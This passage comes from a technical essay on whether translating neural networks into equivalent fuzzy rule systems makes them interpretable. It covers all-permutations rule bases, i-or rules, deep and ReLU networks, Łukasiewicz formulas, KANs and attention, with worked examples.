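Multiplying out the squares shows that both exponents contain −(y² + k²)/(2σ²). "Positive" adds ky/σ² to this and "negative" subtracts it. The common part cancels in the fraction

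[positive(y) − negative(y)] / [positive(y) + negative(y)] = tanh(ky/σ²).

A network with one unit and no output bias has two rules, with conclusions a and −a. Their weighted average is a times this fraction.

With several units, the firing strength of a rule is the product of its memberships. The total strength of all the rules equals the product of the brackets [positive(y_j) + negative(y_j)], one for each unit, because multiplying out the brackets produces every pattern of signs exactly once. Now take only the parts of the conclusions that contain a_1. They enter with a plus in the half of the rules where y_1 is positive and with a minus in the other half, so together they give a_1 · [positive(y_1) − negative(y_1)] times the brackets of all the other units. Dividing by the total strength cancels those other brackets and leaves a_1 · tanh(ky_1/σ²). The same happens for every unit, and the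 output bias, which every conclusion contains, survives the averaging unchanged:

f = a_0 + Σ_j a_j · tanh(k·y_j/σ²).

If k = σ², this is exactly the formula of the tanh network.

The logistic networks of the 1997 theorem fit too, since σ(z) = ½ + ½·tanh(z/2). Take the earlier example with the output 80·σ(2x_1 − x_2) − 30·σ(x_2). In tanh form it has a_0 = 25, a_1 = 40 and a_2 = −15, and Gaussians with k = 2 and a width of 2 give the required tanh(y/2). At the input (1.5, 0.5) the sums are 2.5 and 0.5:

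| 2x_1 − x_2 | x_2 | Firing strength | Conclusion | Strength × conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, 0.969 | positive, 0.755 | 0.732 | 50 | 36.6 |
| positive, 0.969 | negative, 0.458 | 0.444 | 80 | 35.5 |
| negative, 0.080 | positive, 0.755 | 0.060 | −30 | −1.8 |
| negative, 0.080 | negative, 0.458 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.272 | | 70.3 |

The average is 70.3/1.272 = 55.3, the same output as before. These rules are less misleading than the 1997 rules for the same network. Each conclusion is the output the network approaches as each unit turns fully on or off (50 is 80 − 30, with both on), and the actual output always lies between the lowest and highest conclusions. The strongest rule has the conclusion 50, a fair approximation of 55.3.

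Kolman and Margaliot call their model "Mamdani-type", while Mantas and colleagues class it among TSK rules with constant output. Both descriptions can be right, because the two kinds of rule give the same output when the consequent sets have equal areas.

### The words "positive" and "negative"

The Gaussian sets fit their labels badly for large sums. A sum of 10 is positive, yet with k = 2 and a width of 2 it belongs to "positive" only to degree 0.0003. The output is still correct because the sum belongs to "negative" to a degree about 22,000 times smaller, and the weighted average depends only on the ratio. Many other pairs of curves have the same ratio, including Gaussians with k = 4 and σ² = 8, and a logistic curve for "positive" with its complement for "negative". With the logistic pair, a sum of 10 is positive to degree 0.99995, a sum of 0 is positive to degree 0.5, and the firing strengths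 always add up to 1.

The logistic pair is therefore the better choice for a reader, and "positive" describes its curve more naturally than the 1997 wording, "greater than approximately 2.2". But the network's formula gives no reason to prefer one pair over another, so whoever translates it chooses the words. The conditions still concern whole hidden sums, which is why Benítez and colleagues rejected their own first version of the 1997 rules.

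### Rules as a starting point for a network

Kolman and Margaliot also wanted to put knowledge into networks. According to their *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009), every standard network has an equivalent rule base of this kind, and every such rule base has an equivalent network. An engineer can therefore write the rules first, convert them into weights and train from there.

Suppose an operator wants a fan speed of 90 in hot and humid air, 60 in hot and dry air, 50 in mild and humid air, and 20 in mild and dry air. The numbers a_0 = 55, a_1 = 20 and a_2 = 15 reproduce all four speeds, so the network is

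speed = 55 + 20·tanh(y_1) + 15·tanh(y_2),

where y_1 is positive in hot air and y_2 in humid air. The engineer still has to choose where "hot" begins. With y_1 = (temperature − 25)/5 and y_2 = (humidity − 55)/15, the speed at 30°C and 70% is about 82.

But the operator can't choose the four speeds freely, because three numbers determine them. The speeds for "hot and humid" and "mild and dry" must add up to the same total as the other two (90 + 20 = 60 + 50). If the operator decides that humidity matters only in hot weather and asks for 90, 60, 20 and 20, the totals are 110 and 80, so no choice of a_0, a_1 and a_2 gives those rules. An ordinary list of fuzzy rules can express this interaction.

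This restriction also shows how repetitive the rule base is, since its 2^m conclusions contain only m + 1 independent numbers. A network with ten hidden units gives 1,024 rules, but all their conclusions follow from the output bias and the ten output weights by addition and subtraction. The rules take over a thousand lines to express what the formula shows in one, that each unit contributes separately to the output.

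### Cutting the rules down

*Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* has a chapter on simplifying the rules, placed between its chapters on the equivalence and on extracting knowledge. All but the smallest networks need a step like this, and the structure of the rule base allows large reductions with a known loss of accuracy.

Removing a hidden unit halves the number of rules. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, removing unit j changes the output by less than |a_j|, so the change is small when the output weight is small. In the worked example, removing the unit with a_2 = −15 leaves two rules, with conclusions 65 and −15. Their weighted average at (1.5, 0.5) is 58.9, compared with the network's 55.3. When a hidden sum has the same sign for all the data, replacing that unit's tanh with a constant also halves the number of rules. For example, if x_2 were never below 6, tanh(x_2/2) would never be below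 0.995, and replacing it with 1 would change the output by at most about 0.07.

After either cut, the rules are exactly equivalent to a smaller network instead of the original. An engineer could get that smaller network directly by deleting the unit or replacing it with a constant, without ever writing out the large rule base. Each cut only halves the number of rules, which doubles with every hidden unit. To bring a network with 128 hidden units down to 128 rules, an engineer would have to remove 121 of the units.

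Another way to handle the 2^m rules is to look only at the strongest one for a given input. That rule is easy to find, because its labels are the signs of the hidden sums. It was a fair summary with two units, but with more units the output becomes a blend of many rules. If every sum has its likelier sign to degree 0.9, using the logistic pair, the strongest rule has 81% of the total strength with two units, 35% with ten and about 0.0001% with 128.

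Kolman and Margaliot's main demonstration of knowledge extraction used a network that identifies digits on an LED display, where each digit is formed from seven segments that are either lit or dark. Kolman and Margaliot (2007), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base*, reported that their method gave "a symbolic and comprehensible description of the knowledge learned by the network". The paper, published two years after their paper on white boxes, introduced the problem by calling the black-box character of neural networks a major drawback.

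The LED task is a good test of whether people can read the extracted rules, because they can compare them with a known table of the ten digits, which was not possible for the cancer network. If no segment ever fails, this table solves the task, and five segments (the top, the middle, the upper left, the upper right and the lower left) are enough to tell all ten digits apart. In the benchmark, segments can fail, so the best answer for some patterns is only the most probable digit, but readers can still make the comparison.

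In *Neural Network Rule Extraction and the LED Display Recognition Problem* (2010), Setiono and Tanaka later tried the same problem without fuzzy rules. They pruned their networks, removing hidden units and connections the networks could do without, and found that small networks could still recognise all ten digits. They then extracted crisp rules, whose conditions are either true or false, and judged them simpler and easier to understand than the earlier fuzzy rules. Because they changed both the size of the network and the type of rule, the comparison can't settle how much the crisp form helped, but it does suggest that a large part of the readability came from pruning.

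*Extracting symbolic knowledge from recurrent neural networks* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2009) applies the construction to recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in as input at the next step. It starts from the premise that fuzzy rule systems are "white-boxes", which people can easily understand, check and refine. That description is fair for Mamdani's list of operators' rules, but much less convincing for a thousand rules about hidden sums.

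Duenyas and Margaliot (2015), in *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines*, covered certain support vector machines, which classify a new case by comparing it with selected training examples called support vectors. They consider it an important advantage that the number of rules depends on the number of support vectors. But if the machine makes its comparisons with tanh, each support vector corresponds to one hidden unit, so a machine with 20 support vectors has 2^20 rules, about a million, before any simplification. The advantage is real only for machines with very few support vectors, such as the simple examples in their paper.

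### Two rules and a set of weight vectors

Mantas and colleagues considered the 2^m rules too complex to learn anything from. Their own method applies to networks with one output, h(x) = Σ_j v_j·σ(y_j) + b, that return 1 when h(x) is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. They derive the two rules in three steps.

1. One rule concludes 1 if h(x) is "approximately larger than 0", and the other concludes −1 if it is not. The membership function of "approximately larger than 0" is σ(k·h), a logistic curve that becomes steeper as the constant k grows.
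2. I-or, the operator from the 1997 theorem, splits σ(k·h) into one condition for each hidden unit and one for the output bias b.
3. Each condition on a hidden unit becomes a condition on how similar the input is to the unit's weight vector, which is the list of its input weights with the bias at the end.

To prepare for the third step, the engineer appends a 1 to every input vector, to go with the bias, and scales the result to length 1. A weighted sum then equals the length of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the scaled input. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Without the appended 1, the inputs (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) would become identical after scaling. The network has to learn from the scaled inputs, because otherwise its weighted sums would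 also depend on the length of the input.

The rules match the network less fully here than in the earlier translations. The weighted average of the conclusions 1 and −1 is tanh(k·h/2). It has the same sign as h, so it always indicates the network's class, but it equals 1 or −1 only in the limit as k grows without bound. If h = 0.01 and k = 50, for example, the rules give 0.24. A large k also makes it hard to tell how close the decision was, since h = 0.2 and h = 2 both give almost exactly 1.

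Raising k also causes rounding errors on a computer. In the XOR network below, an input can switch on both hidden units, whose output weights are 1 and −1. With k = 50, the unit that favours the answer 1 then satisfies its condition to a degree that double precision rounds to exactly 1. I-or multiplies odds, and a degree of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so the rule for 1 appears to fire completely when it should hardly fire at all. A program can avoid this by adding the logarithms of the odds, but that sum is k times the network's own output, h.

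### Why "larger" needed a subscript

I-or is a uninorm, and Mantas and colleagues use its neutral degree of 0.5 to word their rules. (A t-norm is a uninorm with a neutral degree of 1, and an "or" is one with 0.) In the rule for class 1, a hidden unit with a positive output weight gives a supporting condition, which holds to a degree between 0.5 and 1. An input completely unlike the weight vector therefore makes the condition neutral rather than false. A hidden unit with a negative output weight gives an opposing condition, which holds to a degree between 0 and 0.5, so even an input that fits the words perfectly makes it at most half true. Mantas and colleagues therefore join the supporting conditions with "OR" and the opposing ones with "AND", let the two groups offset each other, and mark the difference with subscripts on their comparatives, "larger-OR" and "smaller-AND".

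Their threshold for similarity is the value at which a supporting condition holds to degree 0.75. It depends on k, which has no effect on the class. The first hidden unit of their diabetes network has a weight vector of length 22.3 and an output weight of 1.975. Its threshold moves as follows:

| k | Threshold for the cosine | Angle between input and weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 89° |
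| 50 (the value Mantas and colleagues chose) | −0.20 | 102° |
| 5,000 | −0.41 | 114° |

All three versions put every patient in the same class. At k = 50, a patient counts as "similar" to the weight vector even when the two are more than a right angle apart. At k of about 3 billion, the threshold reaches −1, which no cosine can fall below, so every patient meets the condition. The conclusions match the network's outputs of 1 and −1 exactly only in the limit where the wording no longer distinguishes patients.

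### XOR and diabetes

For XOR, Mantas and colleagues coded the inputs and answers as −1 and 1 and trained a network with two hidden units, whose weight vectors are w_1 and w_2. The rule for the answer 1 has three conditions: the input's similarity to w_2 is larger-OR than −0.06, its similarity to w_1 is smaller-AND than −0.06, and −0.5 is approximately larger than 0.

The last condition comes from the output bias and does not depend on the input. It is true only to a degree of about 10^(−11), but the rule can fire almost fully because i-or lets a strong match with w_2 outweigh it. Mantas and colleagues interpret the bias more sensibly in the opposite rule, where "−0.5 is approximately smaller than 0" is nearly always true and makes −1 the default answer. An input must be similar to w_2 and not to w_1 to change that answer.

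The wording doesn't help with the next step, because the thresholds for w_1 and w_2 are the same. Mantas and colleagues instead compared the two weight vectors, each with three components, and saw that they differ only in the third, the bias. The bias decides the outcome only when the contributions of x_1 and x_2 cancel, which happens when x_1 = −x_2. They concluded that the answer is −1 unless x_1 is approximately equal to −x_2. This is a short, correct description of XOR, and much clearer than the rules that the 2002 method produces for it.

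The diabetes network, which was right for 154 of its 192 test cases, shows the same division of labour on real data. It uses eight measurements from each patient, including glucose concentration and age, but its rules mention none of them. In words, the answer is "diabetes" if the patient resembles w_1 sufficiently and w_2 insufficiently to overcome the default of "no diabetes". Mantas and colleagues then called w_1 the prototype of a diabetic patient and w_2 the prototype of a healthy one, and looked for large weights that differed between the two:

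- In w_1, glucose concentration has a weight of 12.8, body mass index 9.3 and the diabetes pedigree function (a measure of family history) 5.8. They concluded that high values of these three characterise diabetes.
- In w_2, serum insulin has a weight of 6 and age has −22.6. They concluded that high insulin and low age characterise patients without diabetes.

Every medical statement here comes from an input weight, and the sign of the unit's output weight shows whether it counts for or against diabetes. Both weights were available before the translation. Mantas and colleagues say it is necessary to analyze the weight vectors once the rules exist.

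The word "prototype" is also too strong. The age weight alone accounts for 85% of the squared length of w_2. Since that weight is negative and no patient has a negative age, no patient's input vector can have a cosine above 0.38 with the supposed prototype of a healthy person, so the angle between them is always at least 67°. The unit mostly measures youth. Mantas and colleagues judged the extracted knowledge "intuitively correct", and few people would disagree about glucose, body mass and family history. But a doctor might well question a rule that treats high insulin as a sign of health, because people who are developing type 2 diabetes often have high insulin levels, as their bodies respond to it poorly.

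### Where the complexity went

Mantas and colleagues compared the three exact translations by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule. The table applies their counts to two single-output networks, leaving out the biases. One is the size of the breast cancer network, and the other could classify images of 28 by 28 pixels.

| Translation | Size for n inputs and m hidden units | n = 9, m = 2 | n = 784, m = 128 |
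|---|---|---|---|
| Benítez and colleagues | m rules of n conditions | 2 rules, 18 conditions | 128 rules, 100,352 conditions |
| Kolman and Margaliot | 2^m rules of m conditions | 4 rules, 8 conditions | 3.4 × 10^38 rules, 4.4 × 10^40 conditions |
| Mantas and colleagues | 2 rules of m conditions | 2 rules, 4 conditions | 2 rules, 256 conditions |

By this measure, the method of Mantas and colleagues is the simplest for both networks. But the measure counts "x_2 is greater than approximately 2.2", which contains one number, the same as "x is similar to w_1", which refers to a list of n weights and a bias. Applying any of the translations to a new case requires all the input weights, 18 in the small network and 100,352 in the large one.

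The complexity of the 1997 rules is visible as a long list of thresholds. The all-permutations rule base has the same weights inside the hidden sums y_j. Its 3.4 × 10^38 conclusions add no information, because they can all be computed from 129 numbers. Mantas and colleagues keep their rules short by putting the weights in vectors that the rules refer to by name.

For the image network, the two rules would contain 128 names, w_1 to w_128, each standing for 784 weights and a bias. Those weights might still be worth looking at, since an engineer can print one unit's 784 weights as a 28 by 28 pixel picture and see which parts of the image the unit responds to. The rules would also show whether each unit counts for or against the answer, which is the sign of one output weight.

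## Networks with many layers

The proofs from 1993 to 2006 mostly concern networks with one hidden layer, while current networks have dozens, each taking the outputs of the layer below as its inputs. In 2002, Castro, Mantas and Benítez considered networks with two or more hidden layers. Extending the 1997 rules in the obvious way keeps them exact, but they found the resulting rules hard to understand and proposed a different extension.

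### Rules inside rules

The inputs to a second hidden layer are the outputs of the first, and each of those outputs is already the firing strength of a rule. Take the two units from the earlier example, σ(2x_1 − x_2) and σ(x_2), and let a unit in a second layer give them weights of 3 and −2. With i-or, its condition is:

(x_1 is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or x_2 is not greater than approximately 2.2) is greater than approximately 0.73 i-or (x_2 is greater than approximately 2.2) is not greater than approximately 1.1.

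At the input (1.5, 0.5), the inner conditions, shown in brackets, hold to degrees 0.924 and 0.622. The outer conditions hold to degrees 0.941 and 0.224, and i-or combines these into 0.822, which equals σ(3 × 0.924 − 2 × 0.622). The outer conditions are a problem because they concern how true the inner ones are. A degree of truth can't exceed 1, so most people would accept "not greater than approximately 1.1" without looking at the input, yet here it is true only to degree 0.224.

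Each added layer also multiplies the length of the rules. In a network with nine inputs and ten units in each layer, the rule for a first-layer unit has nine conditions on the inputs. The rule for a second-layer unit has 90, for a third-layer unit 900 and for a fourth-layer unit 9,000. The fourth-layer unit depends on only 300 weights, but its nested rule repeats the conditions of each lower unit wherever a higher unit uses it.

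### A chain of one-layer systems

The remedy of Castro and colleagues is to insert a linear layer between the hidden layers. A linear unit passes on its weighted sum without applying the S-curve. In the example, one such unit computes u = 3σ(2x_1 − x_2) − 2σ(x_2). The second-layer unit was computing this sum anyway, so the network's outputs don't change. But the part of the network up to u now has one hidden layer and a linear output, which is all the 1997 theorem requires, and so does the part after u. If the second-layer unit has an output weight of 50, the network becomes two short rule systems, one feeding the other:

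- If x_1 is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or x_2 is not greater than approximately 2.2, then u = 3.
- If x_2 is greater than approximately 2.2, then u = −2.
- If u is greater than approximately 2.2, then y = 50.

At (1.5, 0.5), u is 1.53, the last rule fires with strength 0.822, and y is 41.1. Each further layer now adds to the number of rules instead of multiplying it. A network with nine inputs, four hidden layers of ten units and one output becomes 310 rules, and only the first hundred have more than one condition.

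The drawback is that u need not match any quantity that people have a word for. An engineer who designs such a chain by hand chooses the middle variable first. For example, one set of rules might determine "discomfort" from temperature and humidity, and a second set might determine the fan speed from discomfort. Training adjusts the network only to improve its final output.

The middle variables also depend on how the translator sets up the linear layer. Two linear units could compute p, the sum of the first-layer outputs, and q, their difference. Since 0.5p + 2.5q equals 3σ(2x_1 − x_2) − 2σ(x_2), the network still gives the same answers. The last rule would then begin "if p is greater than approximately 4.4 i-or q is greater than approximately 0.88", although p is always less than 2. Anyone interpreting u or p is therefore partly interpreting the translator's choice.

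### ReLU, SiLU and GELU units

Few networks now use logistic units in their hidden layers. The fuzzy readings below of the units that replaced them are direct calculations from those units' formulas and do not rely on a published theorem.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. This can be written as the rule "if z is greater than 0, then z". The conclusion is a linear function of the inputs, as in a TSK rule, but the condition is crisp. The rule describes the computation exactly, unlike the wording "greater than approximately 2.2". Because the condition is a hard step, the 1997 method can't split it into one condition per input. A condition such as "2x_1 − x_2 is greater than 0" is easy enough to follow, but a condition on a sum of several hundred inputs is not.

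The SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, outputs z·σ(z). Here σ(z) is the firing strength and z the conclusion of the TSK rule "if z is positive, then z", with the logistic curve as the membership function of "positive". If the rule "if z is not positive, then 0" is added, the weighted average of the two conclusions is also z·σ(z). The unit outputs 1.76 at z = 2 and −0.27 at z = −1, where the first rule still fires with strength 0.27. I-or can split the condition into one per input, but the conclusion still contains the whole weighted sum.

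GELU units, which many language models use, output z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean z and standard deviation 1 is above 0. The rule is the same, with a slightly different curve for "positive". Duch's interpretation of S-curves as the effect of measurement error is exact for Φ, whereas it was approximate for the logistic function.

### Counting the rules in one layer

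GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains layers with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs. For a layer of this size with logistic hidden units, the 1997 theorem gives one rule for each pair of hidden unit and output. That makes 3,072 × 768 = 2,359,296 rules with 768 conditions each, or about 1.8 billion conditions in total.

Most of that is repetition, since each unit's conditions appear 768 times, once for every output. If a rule's conclusion can be a list of 768 numbers, each unit needs only one rule and the total falls to 3,072. These rules contain about 2.4 million thresholds and as many numbers in their conclusions, which together match the layer's 4.7 million weights. GPT-2 small has twelve such layers, so the shorter form still gives 36,864 rules, not counting the attention layers.

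According to Wu and colleagues, a fuzzy system is harder to interpret when it has more rules and when inputs activate too many of them. A logistic layer has both problems, since all of its rules fire for every input. The 768 inputs are also middle variables, like u in the small example, so even a rule with one condition would be about a number that nobody has named.

### One rule for each corner

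A ReLU network can be translated exactly into a fuzzy rule system as a whole, without translating each layer separately. *On equivalence between Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems with triangular membership functions* (Bede, Kreinovich and Toth, 2025) proves this for any number of layers, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region. *Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Systems with Triangular Membership Functions as Interpretable Neural Networks*, a 2021 conference paper, gave an earlier constructive proof linking ReLU networks to rules with triangular sets.

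With two inputs, the graph of a ReLU network is a surface made of flat pieces. The proof divides the region into triangles so that the surface is flat over each one, and writes one rule for every corner. Each rule's conclusion is the network's output at that corner, and its membership function is a pyramid that falls from 1 at the corner to 0 at the far edges of the surrounding triangles. Inside any triangle, three pyramids overlap and their heights sum to 1, so the rules produce the flat surface through the three corner values. The network is also flat there and has the same corner values, so the rules match it everywhere in the region. Triangular sets are therefore exact for ReLU networks, although they could only approximate a logistic curve.

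With one input, the pyramids are triangles and the rules can be very clear. The function max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, 2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. It needs two ReLU units and three rules: if x is about 0, then 0; if x is about 0.5, then 1; if x is about 1, then 0. Feeding the result into an identical pair of units gives a function with two peaks and five rules. Each further pair doubles the number of peaks, so ten layers of two units need 1,025 rules, and twenty need more than a million. A chain of rule systems would only need to apply the same three rules ten or twenty times.

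The rules also become less clear with more inputs. Each condition has the form "if (x, y) is M_1", where M_1 is a pyramid over both inputs. M_1 generally doesn't separate into conditions on each input, such as "x is small and y is large", so it has no simple description in words.

Bede and colleagues tried the method on a network with two inputs and three hidden units, trained to imitate 1 − e^(−x²−y²). They chose one triangle and wrote its three rules, with conclusions of 0.634, 0.173 and 0.642. At 5,000 points inside the triangle, the rules and the network differed by less than 10^(−5). Outside it they disagreed, as expected of rules for a single triangle. Bede and colleagues say the method makes neural networks easier to explain, but this test measured only numerical agreement, not whether the three rules helped anyone understand the function. They leave the extension to deep learning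 for future research.

### Formulas instead of rules

Other recent work translates ReLU networks into formulas of fuzzy logic, which need not take the form of if-then rules. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which "a and b" has the truth value max(0, a + b − 1), "a or b" has min(1, a + b) and "not a" has 1 − a. These operations only add, subtract and cut off values at a limit, all of which ReLU networks can do.

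*Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) gives an algorithm for networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. The algorithm replaces each ReLU with units that cut off at both 0 and 1, turns each unit into a formula, and substitutes the formulas of lower layers into those above. For example, a unit that computes x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − 1, cut off at 0 and 1, becomes "x_1 and x_3 and not x_2", which is close to an ordinary sentence if the inputs have names.

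Larger weights make the formulas much longer. For whole-number weights whose sizes add up to m, one unit's formula can contain up to 2^m − 1 variable occurrences, which is more than a million for m = 20. Depth also lengthens the formulas. The single-peak function above becomes "(x or x) and not (x and x)". The repetition matters because degrees of truth add up. Substituting this formula into itself for ten layers produces 4^10 occurrences of x, or about a million, so the result is far longer than the list of 1,025 rules.

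Zhang and Bölcskei judged the extracted formulas by length. They generated random formulas, built networks from them and ran the algorithm, with 500 trials for each setting. The formulas extracted from deep networks were almost as short as the originals, while those from networks with one hidden layer were much longer. The researchers' stated aim was to describe in logic the data that a network learned from, but they built these networks from formulas instead of training them on data.

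Zhang and Bölcskei's later paper, *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), keeps a separate formula for every unit, written in the variables of the layer below. This is the logical counterpart of the 2002 chain, and it has the same unnamed variables. It avoids the explosion in length, since ten layers of the peak function need about thirty formulas with two variables each. Their main theorem is that two ReLU networks, apart from certain degenerate cases, compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of the logic can turn one into the other. Networks with different numbers of layers, and so with different middle variables, can therefore compute the same function, and a formula for a middle layer describes one of many possible ways to compute it.

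Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, allow inputs in any bounded range from −k to k and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. They show that ReLU networks with fractional weights can express the same functions, up to this scaling, as Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. Under this scaling, a truth value of 0.5 means only that a unit's activation is 0. The theorem concerns which functions the formulas can express, and the formula for a given network may be far too long to read.

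### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), a design from 2024, learn a separate curve for every connection between units. Each curve is usually a sum of B-splines, which are smooth bumps spaced along the input's range. The bumps lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 at every point in that range, so each curve can be rewritten directly as a small TSK system with one rule per bump, such as "if x is about 0.3, then 1.2". Each rule has only one condition, so these rules are individually easier to read than those in the other deep designs.

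A rule's conclusion can differ from the curve's value at the centre of its bump. The usual cubic bump peaks at only 2/3, so if the neighbouring rules have conclusions of 0, the curve's value at 0.3 is 0.8 instead of 1.2. The original design also adds a SiLU term to each curve, which needs another rule. With eight bumps per curve, a layer from 768 inputs to 768 outputs has about 4.7 million rules, not counting the rules for the SiLU terms.

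*KANFIS* (2026) cites the older equivalence between B-spline networks and fuzzy systems as its foundation and puts trainable spline curves into the conditions of its rules. The model it introduces is fuzzy by design, so good results from it would not show that people can read an ordinary trained KAN.

### Attention

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention layers decide how much each position in a text draws on the others. A position sends out a query q, a list of numbers, and every position i that it can draw on offers a key k_i and a value v_i. The layer scores each key by q·k_i, the sum of the products of matching entries, and turns the scores into weights with the same exponential formula as the gate of a mixture of experts (the softmax). Its output is the average of the values with these weights. Apart from a scaling constant that the formula leaves out,

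exp(q·k_i) = exp(‖q‖²/2) · exp(‖k_i‖²/2) · exp(−‖q − k_i‖²/2).

The factor that depends only on q is the same for every key, so it cancels in the division. The factor that depends on the distance between q and k_i is a Gaussian membership function. Attention is therefore a TSK system with one rule per key, "if the query is close to k_i, then output v_i". Each rule also has an extra weight that grows with the length of its key.

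A key's length can outweigh its closeness to the query. Suppose q = (1, 0) and the keys are (1, 0) and (3, 0). The query equals the shorter key, but the dot products are 1 and 3, so the softmax gives the longer key 88% of the weight. The closest key is guaranteed to get the most weight only when all keys have the same length.

The rules also change with each text, because the keys and values come from the text itself. A text of 1,000 positions produces up to 1,000 rules for each unit of attention. Training stores only the matrices that generate the queries, keys and values, and the calculation above doesn't turn those into rules.

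Few equivalence proofs for attention seem to have been published. Recent papers that combine attention with fuzzy rules build a new kind of layer instead. *FISformer* (2026), a model for forecasting time series, replaces the usual comparison of queries and keys with a fuzzy system that has trainable Gaussian sets. *A Fuzzy-based Approach to Predict Human Interaction by Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (2024) combines TSK rules with attention to analyse recordings of brain activity. Both models contain fuzzy rules by design, so neither paper provides a rule list for an already trained transformer.

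## From equivalence to understanding: the argument step by step

Benítez and colleagues started from a theorem about a function and ended with a claim about what people can understand. To get from one to the other, they need at least four premises:

1. The network computes the same function as a rule base R.
2. R consists of fuzzy rules.
3. People understand fuzzy rules.
4. If a system that people understand computes the same function as a network, the network is not a black box.

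If all four are true, and "fuzzy rule" has the same meaning in the second and third, the conclusion follows.

The theorem proves the first premise for networks with one hidden layer of logistic units and weighted sums as outputs. But each of these networks is equivalent to many rule bases, because a translator can divide a unit's bias among the conditions in any way, and each division gives different thresholds.

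### Two meanings of "fuzzy rule"

In *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, Zadeh (1973) lets any function with values from 0 to 1 be the membership function of a fuzzy set. For example, sin²(50x) defines a fuzzy set A, even though it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back about 16 times as x goes from 0 to 1. "If x is A, then 3" is then a fuzzy rule, but that does not make it understandable.

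The premise that people understand fuzzy rules seems plausible because of a different kind of rule, such as those Mamdani's operators wrote, in which the sets represent ordinary words. For example, Zadeh defines "several" over the whole numbers from 1 to 10 by giving 5 and 6 a membership of 1, 4 and 7 a membership of 0.8, and 3 and 8 a membership of 0.5. Any English speaker can compare these values with their own sense of the word and object, for instance, that 8 is too many.

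The 1997 theorem shows that R consists of fuzzy rules in the formal sense. But people can be expected to understand fuzzy rules only in the everyday sense, where the words fit the degrees. In the 1997 rules, the words often don't fit. For example, 0.5 is "not greater than approximately 2.2" only to degree 0.378. The argument therefore uses "fuzzy rules" in two different senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

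Some researchers also doubt that people understand fuzzy rules even in the everyday sense. *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* (Duch, Adamczak and colleagues, 2000) ranks fuzzy rules below crisp ones for comprehensibility, partly because fuzzy rules usually have more parameters. It adds that crisp rules can also mislead, since a tiny change in one measurement may switch the answer completely. Duch later wrote that large sets of fuzzy rules are often "as opaque as any black box solution based on neural networks".

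### A perfect translation that explains nothing

Mantas and colleagues begin their own translation with a rule base that fits any network with two possible answers, 1 and −1:

- If h(x) is positive, then 1.
- If h(x) is not positive, then −1.

Here h(x) is the number the network computes before reducing it to a sign. The rules give the network's answer except when h(x) = 0, which the definition of the sets leaves out. There are two rules with one condition each, and the label "positive" describes its set exactly. Mantas and colleagues compare translations by counting rules and conditions, and no useful translation could do better by that measure. But finding out whether h(x) is positive still requires running the network, and they comment immediately after the theorem that "the interpretability has not been improved".

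This example is a stronger objection to the 1997 argument than the double meaning of "fuzzy rule", because here the words fit. If the four premises were enough, writing down these two rules would stop any two-class network, whatever its size or depth, from being a black box. For a network that decides whether a photograph shows a cat, the first rule amounts to "if the network's score for 'cat' is positive, then the answer is 'cat'".

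A readable rule therefore needs more than words that fit. Its conditions must concern quantities that the reader already knows, such as temperature or age, and the reader must be able to combine them. The exact translations of networks with one hidden layer meet these requirements to different extents:

| Translation | What the conditions concern | Do the words fit the sets? | What joins the conditions |
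|---|---|---|---|
| Radial-basis units | The inputs | Yes ("about 30") | Product |
| Logistic units, 1997 | The inputs | Poorly | I-or |
| All-permutations rule base | Weighted sums in the hidden layer | Yes, with a logistic pair of sets | Product |
| One-condition system | The network's own output | Yes | Nothing to join |

Only the radial-basis rules have something familiar in every column, and they still become unreadable when there are fifty inputs.

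### A connective without a complete truth table

People usually learn "and" and "or" from cases where each statement is simply true or false. The product agrees with "and" in all of these cases, since 1 × 1 = 1 while 1 × 0 and 0 × 0 are both 0. I-or is undefined when one statement is completely true and the other completely false, because its formula becomes 0/0. Mantas and colleagues therefore exclude the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the operator's domain.

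I-or gives 1 when both statements are true and 0 when both are false, and "and" and "or" give the same values in those cases. "And" and "or" differ only when one statement is true and the other false, where i-or has no value. A reader therefore can't learn i-or by extending the meaning of "and" or "or", and has to think in terms of odds instead.

A unit described with i-or may still be easy to understand in another form. Duch points out that medical textbooks are full of rules such as "if at least 3 of these 5 symptoms are present, then the conclusion follows". A logistic unit can represent this rule with inputs of 1 for a present symptom and 0 for an absent one, a weight of 4 on each input, and a bias of −10. It outputs 0.12 for two symptoms and 0.88 for three. The 1997 translation of the same unit reads "symptom 1 is greater than approximately 0.55 i-or symptom 2 is greater than approximately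 0.55", and so on for all five, with a sixth condition that always holds to degree 0.00005. A present symptom meets its condition to degree 0.98 and an absent one to degree 0.5.

Both descriptions are equivalent to the unit if the doctor's rule has a gradual boundary. Doctors routinely use the short one, while the long one requires multiplying six odds. Duch thinks that rewriting such units with special operators does not make them more comprehensible. He doesn't test this judgement on readers, but the symptom rule is a good example in its favour.

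### Source code and compiled code

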